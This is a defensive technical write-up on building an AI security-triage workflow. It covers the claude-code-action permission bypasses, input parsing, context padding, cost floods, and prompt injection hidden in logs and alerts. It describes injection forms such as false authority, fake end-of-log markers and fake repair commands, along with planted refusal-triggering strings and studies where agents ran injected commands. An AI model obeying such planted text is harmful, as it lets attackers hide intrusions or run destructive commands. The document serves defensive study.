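Anyone can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, on a software project's public GitHub repository. Anthropic's claude-code-action lets a project run the coding agent Claude Code automatically in response to events in its repository, for example to label each new issue. Used that way, it is a triage workflow that takes in text from the public. By default, the action could read and change code, issues and the repository's other automated workflows, so Anthropic meant to let only people with write access start a run.

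RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, a report for the company GMO Flatt Security, describes three ways around that restriction.

The first was a rule in the permission check that accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", the ending that marks GitHub apps. Anyone can register an app, install it on a repository they own, and use it to open issues on any public repository. The rule had seemed reasonable because administrators usually install the apps on their own repositories. When someone mentioned Claude in a comment, the action also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human, but it skipped this check when it ran a preset prompt, as it did for triage.

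A stranger's app could therefore start a run, and text injected into the issue could make the agent disclose credentials that an attacker could exchange for write access to the code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

The second way to start a run without write access needed no app. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting lists users who may do this, and the value `"*"` admits everyone. Anthropic described the setting in its documentation as a significant risk, suitable only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues. Yet Anthropic's own example file for issue triage used `"*"`, and many projects copied it. Attackers used a similar configuration to compromise Cline in February 2026.

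RyotaK also disputes that labelling is a limited power, because the permission that allows it also allows editing or deleting other people's issues. The run needs a key to Anthropic's model service, which is itself worth stealing, and by default the action posted a summary of its work on a public page.

The third way used that editing permission to reach a more powerful workflow. An attacker stole the labelling run's token. When a trusted developer opened an issue that mentioned Claude, the permission check passed, and the attacker edited the issue before the agent fetched its text. The agent then read the attacker's words in a run that a trusted person had started and that could obtain write access to the code. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the content changes after software checks it but before software uses it.

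RyotaK reported the "[bot]" flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by barring apps from starting runs by default. RyotaK reported the configuration problems on 17 January, and more fixes and bypasses followed from February to April. Anthropic switched off the public summary by default, removed credentials from the environment of programs that the agent launches, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. According to RyotaK, who published the report on 1 June, Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 under CVSS v4.0 and paid $4,800 in rewards.

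### Fixing identity, content and access before a run

A caller could choose or look up both the "[bot]" ending and the ServiceNow email address. A workflow should instead check an identity that the platform has verified and that identity's current permission for the specific resource. It can list administrator-approved apps by account number, which a stranger cannot copy by picking a similar name.

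The workflow should also take a snapshot of the item when it authorises the run and give the model that copy. Anthropic's fix ignored later edits, which keeps out an attacker's new text, but someone with permission to edit a genuine report could make the run skip it by editing it. With a snapshot, the model still assesses the original. If the person who filed a report later adds a missing detail, the workflow can check permissions again and start a new run.

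A workflow can easily make mistakes if it has to work out afterwards what an item looked like when the run was triggered. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that version 1.0.185 of the action found the trigger time by searching the issue's live history. It could pick a later event caused by a less privileged collaborator, and so let in comments written after the authorised start. The security company CodeAnt AI tested this with a comment that contained only a value and no instructions. The agent copied the value into a release approval file and pushed it to the repository. When the testers required the event to come from the person who had started the run, the value did not reach the file. The test used a local repository and simulated GitHub responses. Anthropic validated the finding in August 2026 and rated it 7.5, and Sood knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August.

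An injection classifier would have found little to flag in that comment, because the agent was carrying out a trusted person's task with the wrong data.

The snapshot has to exclude configuration written by an outsider. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* records another flaw in the same action, in which the agent would load settings files from a stranger's proposed code change when an authorised user started a run on it. Version 1.0.74 fixed this by first restoring those files from the project's own branch. Enrichment lookups can't be part of the snapshot because the workflow needs current logs. It should save each result with its time and provenance label.

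The setting that lets anyone start a run should be off by default, and turning it on should switch the run to an account with fewer permissions. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against using the setting at all, even where the workflow has no obvious way to leak data. That is sound advice for a coding agent that can run commands. But a public report form has to accept text from strangers, so its owner must either send reports straight to staff or give the model almost no permissions.

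### Access rules for the three routes

The example company can now replace its single all-powerful account with three.

| Route | Proof of sender | Who may start a run | What the run's account may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall webhook | Signature, timestamp and message ID | The firewall, for listed alert types | Search firewall logs, label the alert, propose closing it or containment |
| Security mailbox | Login to the company's mail system | Any current employee | Look up the reputation of links, label the email, open a ticket |
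| Public form | None | Anyone, because the company has chosen open access | Suggest a label on a new ticket in one queue |

Anyone can type an employee's address in the "From" line, so the mailbox needs a stronger check of who sent a report. A "report phishing" button that works only after login links each report to a verified account. Mail that reaches the mailbox any other way should follow the rules for the public form. Even when the employee is genuine, the run uses the mailbox account's permissions rather than the employee's, because most of what the model reads comes from the sender of the reported email.

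The form's account cannot search logs, close tickets, block domains or isolate computers. Requiring reporters to register would help the company contact them and limit how often each one submits, but it would not establish that they can be trusted, so registration should not add permissions.

These rules change the ranking of the eight abuse cases. An attacker now needs the firewall's key to send an imitation alert, and if a report contains a request for "supporting" lookups, the account that processes it has no permission to make them. The rules don't hinder the intruder who is copying customer records, because the firewall correctly signs an alert that contains the intruder's text.

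## Handling malformed, oversized and obstructive input

The workflow may be unable to process an alert even if its signature is valid. The firewall may send a truncated message, or quote a web request so long that the alert no longer fits in the model's prompt. Attackers can cause these faults on purpose, or write text meant to stop the model from completing its analysis. The workflow must never classify an item as harmless because the analysis failed.

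### Why parsing comes first

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that many security flaws start in the code that parses input. Their approach became known as language-theoretic security. The designer writes a grammar, an exact set of rules for valid input, and keeps it as simple as possible. A dedicated parser then checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code uses any of it. In *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues later developed design patterns for handling input this way.

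Many programs scatter their input checks among the processing steps. A workflow built this way might look up a visitor's address and open a ticket before it detects that the rest of the alert is malformed, so it has already acted on input it should have refused.

Sassaman and colleagues also gave a formal account of attacks that work because two components interpret the same message differently. In one past Android flaw of this kind, the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app could read different contents from the same package. The same can happen with JSON, the text format that most webhooks use. If an alert contains the field "blocked" twice, once as true and once as false, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The code that sets an alert's priority could then treat the attack as blocked while the model treats it as successful. To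 prevent this, the workflow should reject repeated field names, parse each message once, and give every later component the parsed values instead of the original text.

Simple formats are preferable because, above a certain level of complexity, no general procedure can decide whether two parsers will always agree. Ordinary prose has no usable grammar, so a parser can confirm that a report's description is text of a permitted length but cannot tell whether it was written to change the model's verdict. Protecting against such text requires other defences.

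### One malformed alert, eight checks

The checks run in this order:

1. Size limit on the whole message.
2. Content type, the label that tells the receiver which format follows.
3. Strict parse.
4. Schema, a list of the expected fields with the type, permitted values and maximum length of each.
5. Canonical text encoding, which converts different ways of writing the same characters into one form.
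6. Removal or display of invisible characters.
7. Attachment limits.
8. Duplicate detection.

The receiver has to enforce the size limit before it checks the signature, because the check requires the whole body. Otherwise, a sender without a key could exhaust the receiver's memory with one enormous message.

Suppose the example company's firewall sends this alert, in which square brackets describe values too long to print:

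```
{
  "rule":           "SQL injection",
  "time":           "2026-10-02T03:14:07Z",
  "blocked":        "no",
  "source_address": "203.0.113.9",
  "web_address":    [48,000 characters, some in percent codes],
  "browser":        [60 visible characters, 200 invisible ones],
  "capture":        [a 40 KB archive of network traffic]
}
```

| Check | What the code finds | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
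| Size limit | 110 KB, under the route's limit of 1 MB | Accepts the message for reading |
| Content type | JSON, the only type this webhook accepts | Passes the body to the JSON parser |
| Strict parse | Complete JSON with no repeated field names | Produces named values |
| Schema | Text in "blocked", which must be true or false, and a web address over the 4,000-character limit | Marks the alert invalid and records both faults |
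| Canonical text | Percent codes that spell out part of the address | Stores a decoded copy beside the original |
| Invisible characters | 200 in the browser description | Replaces them with a visible note of their number and type |
| Attachment limits | An archive that would unpack to 3 GB | Stops unpacking at 50 MB and sets the archive aside |
| Duplicate detection | Eleven earlier alerts with the same rule, source and address | Adds this one to the group, making twelve |

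The word "no" is the most dangerous fault here. Many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so careless code would record that the firewall had blocked this attack. If the schema check fails, the alert never reaches the model, but the remaining checks still run so the person reviewing it can see every fault at once.

Decoding a field may change its length or produce a character that the schema forbids, so the code has to check the decoded value again. The code should also decode the requested web address as many times as the company's web server does, or the workflow will attribute the request to the wrong page.

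Some invisible characters are legitimate. Persian and several Indian languages use them to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them. Showing invisible characters is usually better than silently deleting them, because 200 of them in a browser description are themselves evidence.

Attachments need limits on their number, type, unpacked size and depth of nesting. Images raise another problem because they can contain text that a model can read but a person can't see. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, describes a test in which Mandiant staff hid a prompt injection in an image displayed at one pixel by one pixel. The model followed the hidden text. A triage workflow that doesn't need images should keep them from the model.

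Every component that reads an item should use the cleaned copy. In another of Mandiant's tests, a customer's chatbot handled a malicious script safely in ordinary replies. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the raw script into an automated browser, which gave them access to other cloud resources.

Duplicate detection should group items without deleting them, and a new item should not inherit the verdict of an old one. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a harmless version, wait for the workflow to close it, and then submit a harmful version similar enough to count as a duplicate.

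### The n8n content-type flaw

A missed content-type check led to a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in n8n, a popular tool for building automated workflows. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), certain workflows that start from web forms let an attacker read files on the server without logging in. Dor Attias of the security company Cyera, who found the flaw, traces it in *Ni8mare* (2026) to confusion over content types and reports that an attacker could go on to take full control of n8n.

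The vulnerable n8n forms accepted file uploads without checking the request's content type. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that this let a caller overwrite an internal record and use it to read other files. n8n released a fix on 18 November 2025, seven weeks before the advisory appeared.

Each route should accept one content type and reject all others before choosing a parser. The software should keep its own records, such as the location of an uploaded file, where requests cannot overwrite them. These measures are the first defence on a public form, because there is no signature to verify.

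### How padding hides evidence

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and many workflows set a lower limit to save money. When an item is too long, the software usually cuts off the end.

Suppose the company's workflow joins an alert's fields together, with the visitor's submitted text before the web address, and keeps only the first 20,000 characters. An intruder puts the attack in the web address and submits 20,000 characters of product reviews with it. The model then receives only the reviews and may reasonably classify the request as harmless, so the intruder can hide the attack without writing any instructions to the model.

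Keeping the end of the text instead of the beginning only changes where the padding has to go. If the software keeps both ends, the attacker can put the evidence in the middle.

Padding can hide malicious code from an AI model even when the whole file fits in the context window. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that AI detection of malicious code fell to 12–18% for files over 3 MB. Some files filled the context window with ordinary library code. Others fitted, but their few malicious lines were hard to find among so many harmless ones.

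Three remedies deal with truncation:

- A limit on each field prevents a long one from pushing out the others. The submitted text might get 4,000 characters and the web address another 4,000, while the firewall's own fields always fit.
- When code shortens a field, it records a truncation flag outside the model's control, along with the original length and the location of the full text.
- The workflow never automatically closes an item that carries the flag.

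Some truncation happens before the workflow receives the alert. If a log collector silently cuts values at 8,192 characters, the workflow should treat any value of exactly that length as truncated.

None of these remedies stops a model from overlooking a few malicious lines in a long text that fits within its input limit. For firewall alerts, ordinary code can help by finding where the detection rule matched and giving the model the surrounding text. This works only when a rule has matched a specific part of the input, which may not be the case for a vulnerability report or a suspicious email.

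### What a flood of reports costs

Suppose someone sends 10,000 reports an hour to the company's public form, each 20,000 tokens long, and the model costs an illustrative $4 per million input tokens.

10,000 × 20,000 = 200 million tokens an hour

200 × $4 = $800 an hour

Each report costs 8 cents to read, so a limit of 30 reports an hour keeps the cost per caller to $2.40 an hour. But an attacker with 334 accounts can send all 10,000 reports in an hour without exceeding that limit. Those accounts may be cheap to create. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which covers a later Mandiant report, mentions attackers building automated registration systems to get around billing limits on commercial AI services.

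The company therefore also needs a global budget, but a single shared budget lets an attacker stop all analysis. The last two rows of the table assume a budget of $40 an hour, which pays for 500 reports.

| Arrangement | Flood reports read per hour | Cost of the flood | Effect on other callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10,000 | $800 | None, while the money lasts |
| 30 per caller, one account | 30 | $2.40 | None |
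| 30 per caller, 334 accounts | 10,000 | $800 | None, while the money lasts |
| One shared budget of $40 | 500 | $40 | Everyone waits once the budget runs out, after three minutes |
| $8 for the form, $32 reserved for the firewall and mailbox | 100 | $8 | Other people using the form wait; alerts and emails continue |

Reserved capacity protects the firewall's alerts from a flood on the form, but not the honest researcher who uses the form during the flood, because the flood uses up the form's share in 36 seconds. The company could set aside part of that share for people whose earlier reports proved useful. This doesn't conflict with the rule that registration should add no permissions, because higher priority doesn't let anyone's text reach another tool.

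Any visitor to the website can trigger firewall alerts, so an attacker could use up the firewall's reserve. Grouping repeated alerts reduces this risk. If one address triggers the same rule 5,000 times, the workflow can assess the group once and record the count, while still assessing an alert for a different rule or server separately. An attacker can defeat simple grouping by varying the source address and the rule, so the workflow should keep part of the reserve for alerts from the firewall's most serious rules.

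### Limits inside a run

The 8-cent figure assumes that the model reads each report once. An agent normally rereads its accumulated text after every tool call, so ten calls on the same report would use at least 200,000 tokens and cost 80 cents, before any discount for repeated text. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* cites an estimate from the security non-profit OWASP that the cost of one turn can rise from about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session to about 50 cents by the hundredth turn, yet no single request looks expensive enough to trigger a limit.

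An agent can waste money without an attacker. In a case from Mandiant's later report, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. Help Net Security reported that the loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. A limit on how many runs a caller can start would not have helped if all the calls belonged to one run.

An attacker can cause a similar loop deliberately. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent that read a poisoned source, and every lookup returned more topics to investigate. According to SC Media, the agent made 500 calls costing $10 and stopped only because the demonstration had a cap. With a call budget, a limit on how deep the agent could follow topics, and an automatic cut-off, it made one call costing 2 cents. Forcepoint chose those prices and had not seen this exact attack in real use, so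 the simulation mainly confirms that such limits work as intended. A triage agent that follows links in a report could encounter the same kind of source.

Each run should have a maximum number of calls, tokens and minutes. Before a run starts, the workflow can deduct the run's maximum cost from the budget, then return the unspent amount when the run ends. If it deducted costs only afterwards, hundreds of simultaneous runs could start before any cost was deducted and together far exceed the budget.

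The workflow should keep its own count of usage as each call happens. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that Amazon's cloud service records a model call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. An alert based on billing data would have come many hours after the accounting agent's loop ended.

The company also needs limits on the model account itself, because a thief with the account's key can bypass the workflow, including any limit on the public form. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

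### Floods of machine-written vulnerability reports

Staff time can run out long before the model budget does. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool whose bug bounty has closed, have documented how that happened and what they tried.

In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the bug bounty that month to remove the incentive for badly researched reports. The project also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026), a February post on Stenberg's blog, called that move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne.

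The false reports then largely disappeared, and accurate ones arrived in even greater numbers. Stenberg credited better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of other projects described the same pattern. By October, curl was at times receiving about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At Nitu's estimate of two or three hours per report, ten a day would occupy about three people full time. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg gives a higher estimate of hours to days per issue and finds that better reports take longer.

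Filtering out machine-written text would make matters worse. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that current reports are typically correct, though far too wordy, and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

From 26 October, curl asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports as public issues, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that the maintainers could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity, and that working in public lets other people help. Attackers can then read about a minor flaw before there is a fix, but several people often find the same flaw with the same tools, so secrecy may gain little. Elektroniktidningen quoted Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, making this argument against embargoes. A company whose product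 isn't open source would find it harder to share the work.

The project also cut the number of open code changes allowed per contributor to two. A limit on unfinished work suits a small team better than an hourly limit because it adjusts to the team's pace.

The number of messages received can understate the amount of work they bring. On 5 November, curl received one automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. It came from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which a curl maintainer had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the email also contained 23 ordinary bugs. An intake limit of one message an hour would have let all 68 findings through, so the example company's form should accept only one finding per submission.

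### Content built to stop the analysis

Some attackers now put text in their malware for the AI models that examine it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analysed macOS malware that steals browser data and stored passwords, and linked it to North Korea with high confidence. The file contains 38 fake system messages that report expired tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. Markers around the messages imitate those an analysis tool might use to separate its instructions from the sample.

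SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make a model abort, shorten or refuse its analysis. It did not report testing them on a model, so it gives no success rate, but the defence doesn't depend on one. The software that starts a run can measure memory and disk space directly, and should never accept a status report from inside a file. If the model stops because it believes a fake error, the software records the run as unfinished. SentinelLABS also advises defenders to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. For malware, ordinary code can extract the file type and network addresses and give the model only those values.

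Attackers can also exploit the safety training that makes models refuse certain requests, and the filters some services use to block conversations that touch on forbidden subjects. If a file or log entry contains text on such a subject, the model may be stopped even though it was only asked to examine the text. SentinelLABS notes that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware included a string intended to stop the coding agent Claude Code from analysing it.

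The best measurements of this effect come from a defensive use. Tracebit sells decoy resources that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. For *Context Bombs* (2026), the company built a realistic cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths, then told AI agents to attack it. In some runs, one decoy password store held a short text designed to trigger a refusal. The study scored 152 runs across five models.

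| Result, averaged across models | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent also planted a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |

For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the rate of administrator access fell from 93% to zero. If the runs were evenly divided, however, each model had only about 15 per condition, and zero successes in 15 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. Tracebit offers these texts to its customers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

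The study shows that a short passage of data can stop a capable model in the middle of a task, but not how often the same passage would stop a triage model. Tracebit's agents were already carrying out an attack, which may have made them more likely to refuse, while a triage model's job is obviously defensive. On the other hand, the agents had usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens before they reached the text, and Tracebit found that most strings that worked in a short prompt failed in those conditions. A triage prompt is often short, so a planted string would make up more of it.

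Different subjects caused different models to refuse. A company could therefore send a refused item to another provider's model, giving that model the same permissions and limits. This would probably defeat an attacker who had prepared for only one model, but an attacker could include several strings to trigger refusals in different models, and the second model might refuse as well.

### Failure never means harmless

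A parse error, timeout, refusal or exhausted budget must never produce the label "harmless". A programmer can easily break this rule by accident, for example by setting the label to "no threat found" at the start of a run and expecting the model to change it if necessary. If the model then times out, the original label remains.

The safer default is "unassessed", which only a complete and valid answer can replace:

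```
item.status = "unassessed"

try:
    answer  = run_model(item, limits)
    verdict = parse_strictly(answer)
except any failure as reason:
    send_to_human_queue(item, reason)
    stop

if item.truncated or item.has_failed_lookup:
    forbid automatic closure

item.status = verdict
```

Parsing the answer strictly also catches most refusals. "I can't help with this" does not match the schema for a verdict, so the code does not need a list of common refusal phrases. An answer that stops halfway fails the same check.

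If a lookup service such as VirusTotal doesn't respond, a workflow that counts detections may record zero, which looks identical to a clean result. The code should store "no answer" as a separate value.

The workflow should handle each item in its own process, so that an attachment that crashes one run doesn't leave later reports unread. One retry after a timeout is sensible, but unlimited retries let a single bad file occupy the workflow indefinitely.

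### Where failed items go

The workflow can reject a failed item, quarantine it, or send it to the human queue, where a person reviews items the workflow cannot process safely.

| Treatment | What happens | Suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The workflow refuses the item and tells the sender why | Malformed reports on the public form | Evidence of a real attack may be lost |
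| Quarantine | The workflow keeps the original in isolated storage, away from the model and ordinary viewers | Attachments that could harm the software that opens them | Nobody may ever examine it |
| Human queue | An analyst reviews the item along with the reason it failed | Firewall alerts, truncated items and refusals | A flood may bury an urgent item |

The form can reject bad input because an honest reporter can correct a mistake and try again. The error message should identify the problem and include another way to make contact, since a researcher's genuine evidence may be a file that breaks parsers. The workflow should not reject signed alerts, because the firewall cannot rewrite its message and the attack it describes may still be under way. When the workflow quarantines an attachment, it should add an entry to the human queue so that someone decides what to do with it.

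An attacker who knows these rules can use them to delay genuine alerts with almost no effort. Suppose the company's analysts can review 30 failed items an hour, and someone sends 1,500 reports that are each slightly too long. Every report gets a truncation flag and joins the human queue, so a genuine alert that arrives next waits 50 hours.

The form should reject text over the length limit instead of truncating it, leaving the sender to shorten it. Each route should have its own queue and its own share of reviewers' time. Grouping items by source and fault would combine many identical failures into one entry with a count. An alarm should sound when the oldest item has waited too long.

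Alerts that fail to parse should be fixed at the source. If a visitor can break the firewall's JSON by putting an odd character in a web address, they can choose which alerts the model never assesses. The firewall should encode all quoted text so that nothing a visitor types can change the structure of the message.

When the queue for human review grows despite these measures, a manager may want the workflow to close old items automatically. An intruder who created the backlog in order to hide one real alert could then wait for the workflow to close that alert before anyone reviewed it.

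## Instructions hidden in logs, alerts and reports

An alert can have a valid signature, parse cleanly and fit within every size limit, and still contain a sentence written to change the model's verdict. The model must read that sentence because it is part of the evidence it has to assess.

### Why evidence carries instructions

Security teams collect hostile traffic on purpose, so attackers can reach a triage model more easily than a model that reads web pages, where they have to publish a page and hope the model visits it. Pandey and Bhujang note that a single web request can contain both a break-in attempt and an instruction telling the model to ignore the attempt. The GhostJacking demonstration showed that blocking the request doesn't keep the instruction from reaching the model.

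The attacker needs very little access. Shah (2026) observes in *LogJack*, a study of agents that debug cloud systems, that applications usually record the input that caused an error, so any user who can trigger an error can write to the log. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) considers an attacker who controls one application's log and can send requests to monitored services. This attacker might get the model to recommend action against a healthy machine or to leak private log contents in its reply. In a factory, acting against the wrong machine could also endanger people.

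Injected instructions can take effect long after they arrive. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions that stay in log storage until an analyst asks a model about those entries. An enrichment lookup could also retrieve them weeks later, during triage of an unrelated alert.

Withholding hostile text from the model would usually withhold evidence too. An SQL injection attempt appears in the web address, and an employee who forwards a suspicious email is asking about its body. The example company can leave out fields irrelevant to a decision, such as the browser description when the rule concerns the web address, but it can't leave out every field an outsider wrote.

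### The main forms

A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions and return a particular verdict. It is the best-known form, and developers train their models against it.

An attacker making a false claim of authority writes that an administrator or team leader has already approved the activity. The claim is plausible because real analysts do approve exceptions. If it were true, it would justify judging the activity harmless, so the attacker doesn't need to ask the model to abandon its task.

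In structural imitation, an attacker copies the markers that divide up a prompt. The attacker might write a fake end-of-log marker, followed by a fake finished analysis. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a log entry with an obvious SQL injection attempt ended this way, and the model summarised it as routine traffic.

The fourth form is disguised as a routine repair procedure and targets agents that can run commands. The log entry describes a believable error, then gives a command as the "documented" fix, with an invented procedure number. Shah found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted an undisguised override in all five trials, but tried to run the command from a fake procedure in five out of five.

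These forms have no fixed set of phrases for a filter to match. McHugh (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that defenders should classify injections by the tool they target and their intended effect, because many different wordings can lead a model to take the same action.

### False authority and imitation in 48 tests

Pandey and Bhujang tested how well common defences protect a model that only gives advice. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, on labelling logs, summarising them and recommending responses. For each task, they generated 200 artificial logs, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and injected text into one field of each malicious log.

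The researchers tried four kinds of injected text: direct overrides, false authority, structural imitation, and instructions made to look like encoded data. They tested each kind with four prompt arrangements on each of the three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. In the first arrangement, which had no defenses, the software pasted the fields directly into the prompt. The second put each field inside named tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a keyword filter that scrubbed suspicious phrases or a restriction on the answers the model could give.

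An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log benign, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or advised against responding.

| Task and injected text | No defence | Tags | Tags and scrubbing | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, structural imitation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
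| Summary, structural imitation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, structural imitation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all tasks and all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never changed a label, and text that looked encoded never worked on any task. These failed attacks serve as a rough control. The model could still recognise the malicious logs, so its 68% error rate under false authority came from the attack.

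The attacks' 96% success rate on summaries came almost entirely from omissions and softened wording. The model didn't explicitly call the activity benign, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly every successful attack. A company that uses a model only for summaries may therefore be doing the least checking on its most vulnerable task.

The averages in the last row overstate how well the defences work, because they include the two kinds of text that mostly failed, which an informed attacker wouldn't use. If the attacker picks the most successful kind for each task, the average attack success rate over the three tasks is 68% with no defence, 43% with tags, 26% with scrubbing and 30% with fixed output. Fixed output is no longer the best defence, though the gap between it and scrubbing is too small to mean much with 120 malicious logs per condition.

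These results come from one model tested on artificial logs, and the attacker couldn't observe a failure and try again. Real log systems also shorten and rewrite fields, which could help or hinder an attack. A newer model would probably do better against some of this text, but the study can't show how much better.

### Instructions split across log entries

Karanjai and colleagues built a larger test set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. They tested three production models against attempts to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information and take over the model's output. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

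By contrast, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, which has not been peer reviewed, reports a success rate of 16.1% over 2,250 runs of a log summariser with five open models. The studies used different models, injected texts and definitions of success, so a company can't use any of their rates to predict results in its own workflow.

Karanjai and colleagues also split an instruction into fragments and placed them in separate log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds nothing suspicious in any fragment, but a model that reads the entries together can piece the instruction together. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

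The example company groups similar alerts, which could help such an attacker by putting entries from the same visitor next to each other. The company should therefore run any filter on the assembled prompt as well as on each field. Assessing each entry in a separate prompt would stop the model from joining fragments, but it would hide patterns such as one visitor trying a password on fifty accounts.

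Input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks together still let 8.4% of attacks succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

### Agents that follow a repair in the log

In Shah's LogJack tests, agents could read cloud logs and error reports and also request cloud or shell commands. Shah wrote 32 hostile texts and 10 harmless ones, placed them in realistic records, and gave each to eight models five times. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

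The instructions told the agent to investigate and fix problems. A second version told it to report its findings without applying any fixes.

| Model | Tried the exact injected command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried the exact command when told not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
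| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The middle column needs to be compared with the results on harmless records, where Llama tried a dangerous command in 44% of trials and Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. Opus's 15.6% on hostile records may therefore reflect a general readiness to make changes. Some of the harmless records described repairs that engineers had already completed, and an agent that repeats old repairs is dangerous even without an attacker.

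Although Sonnet 4.6 never copied the injected command, the hostile text probably did affect it, because it tried no dangerous commands on harmless records. It had also identified an injection in 72% of the hostile trials, but a model can recognise an attack without resisting it. In one trial, Gemini noticed a suspicious web address in the injected command, removed it, and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

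Each percentage for hostile records comes from 160 trials, but these used only 32 different texts, all written by one person. Running each text five times doesn't show how a model would handle different wording. The pattern-matching code that classified commands as dangerous was not separately validated. An agent with a narrower set of tools would have done less damage.

### Why escaping doesn't carry over

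Escaping is a reliable defense against SQL injection. A program that builds a database query might put a visitor's name between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database may read the rest as a command. Escaping changes the typed quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. This works because the query language's fixed grammar determines exactly which characters can end a value.

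A prompt has no grammar that separates data from instructions, and David C argues that nothing in the model separates them either. A false claim that an administrator approved a scan contains no special characters to escape, so the workflow would have to remove the claim itself.

Escaping still has a limited use. If the workflow wraps each field in tags, ordinary code should escape the field's contents so that a visitor can't type a valid closing tag. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping raw fields by default. But a model recognises tags by learned patterns rather than with a strict parser, so it may also respond to an imperfect copy of the tag.

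### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Prompt-level defences often look strong in their first tests because the attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

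The main method was an automated search that proposed several wordings, scored how well each one worked, and started the next round from the best. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

The search often received the defence's own confidence score after each attempt, and the team deliberately gave it plenty of computing power. An outsider writing into a firewall log doesn't have these advantages. An intruder could reduce this disadvantage by practising on a copy of the same product, or by noticing whether the company blocks their address after a particular request. The high success rates show that someone can break these defences, but not how often an ordinary intruder would.

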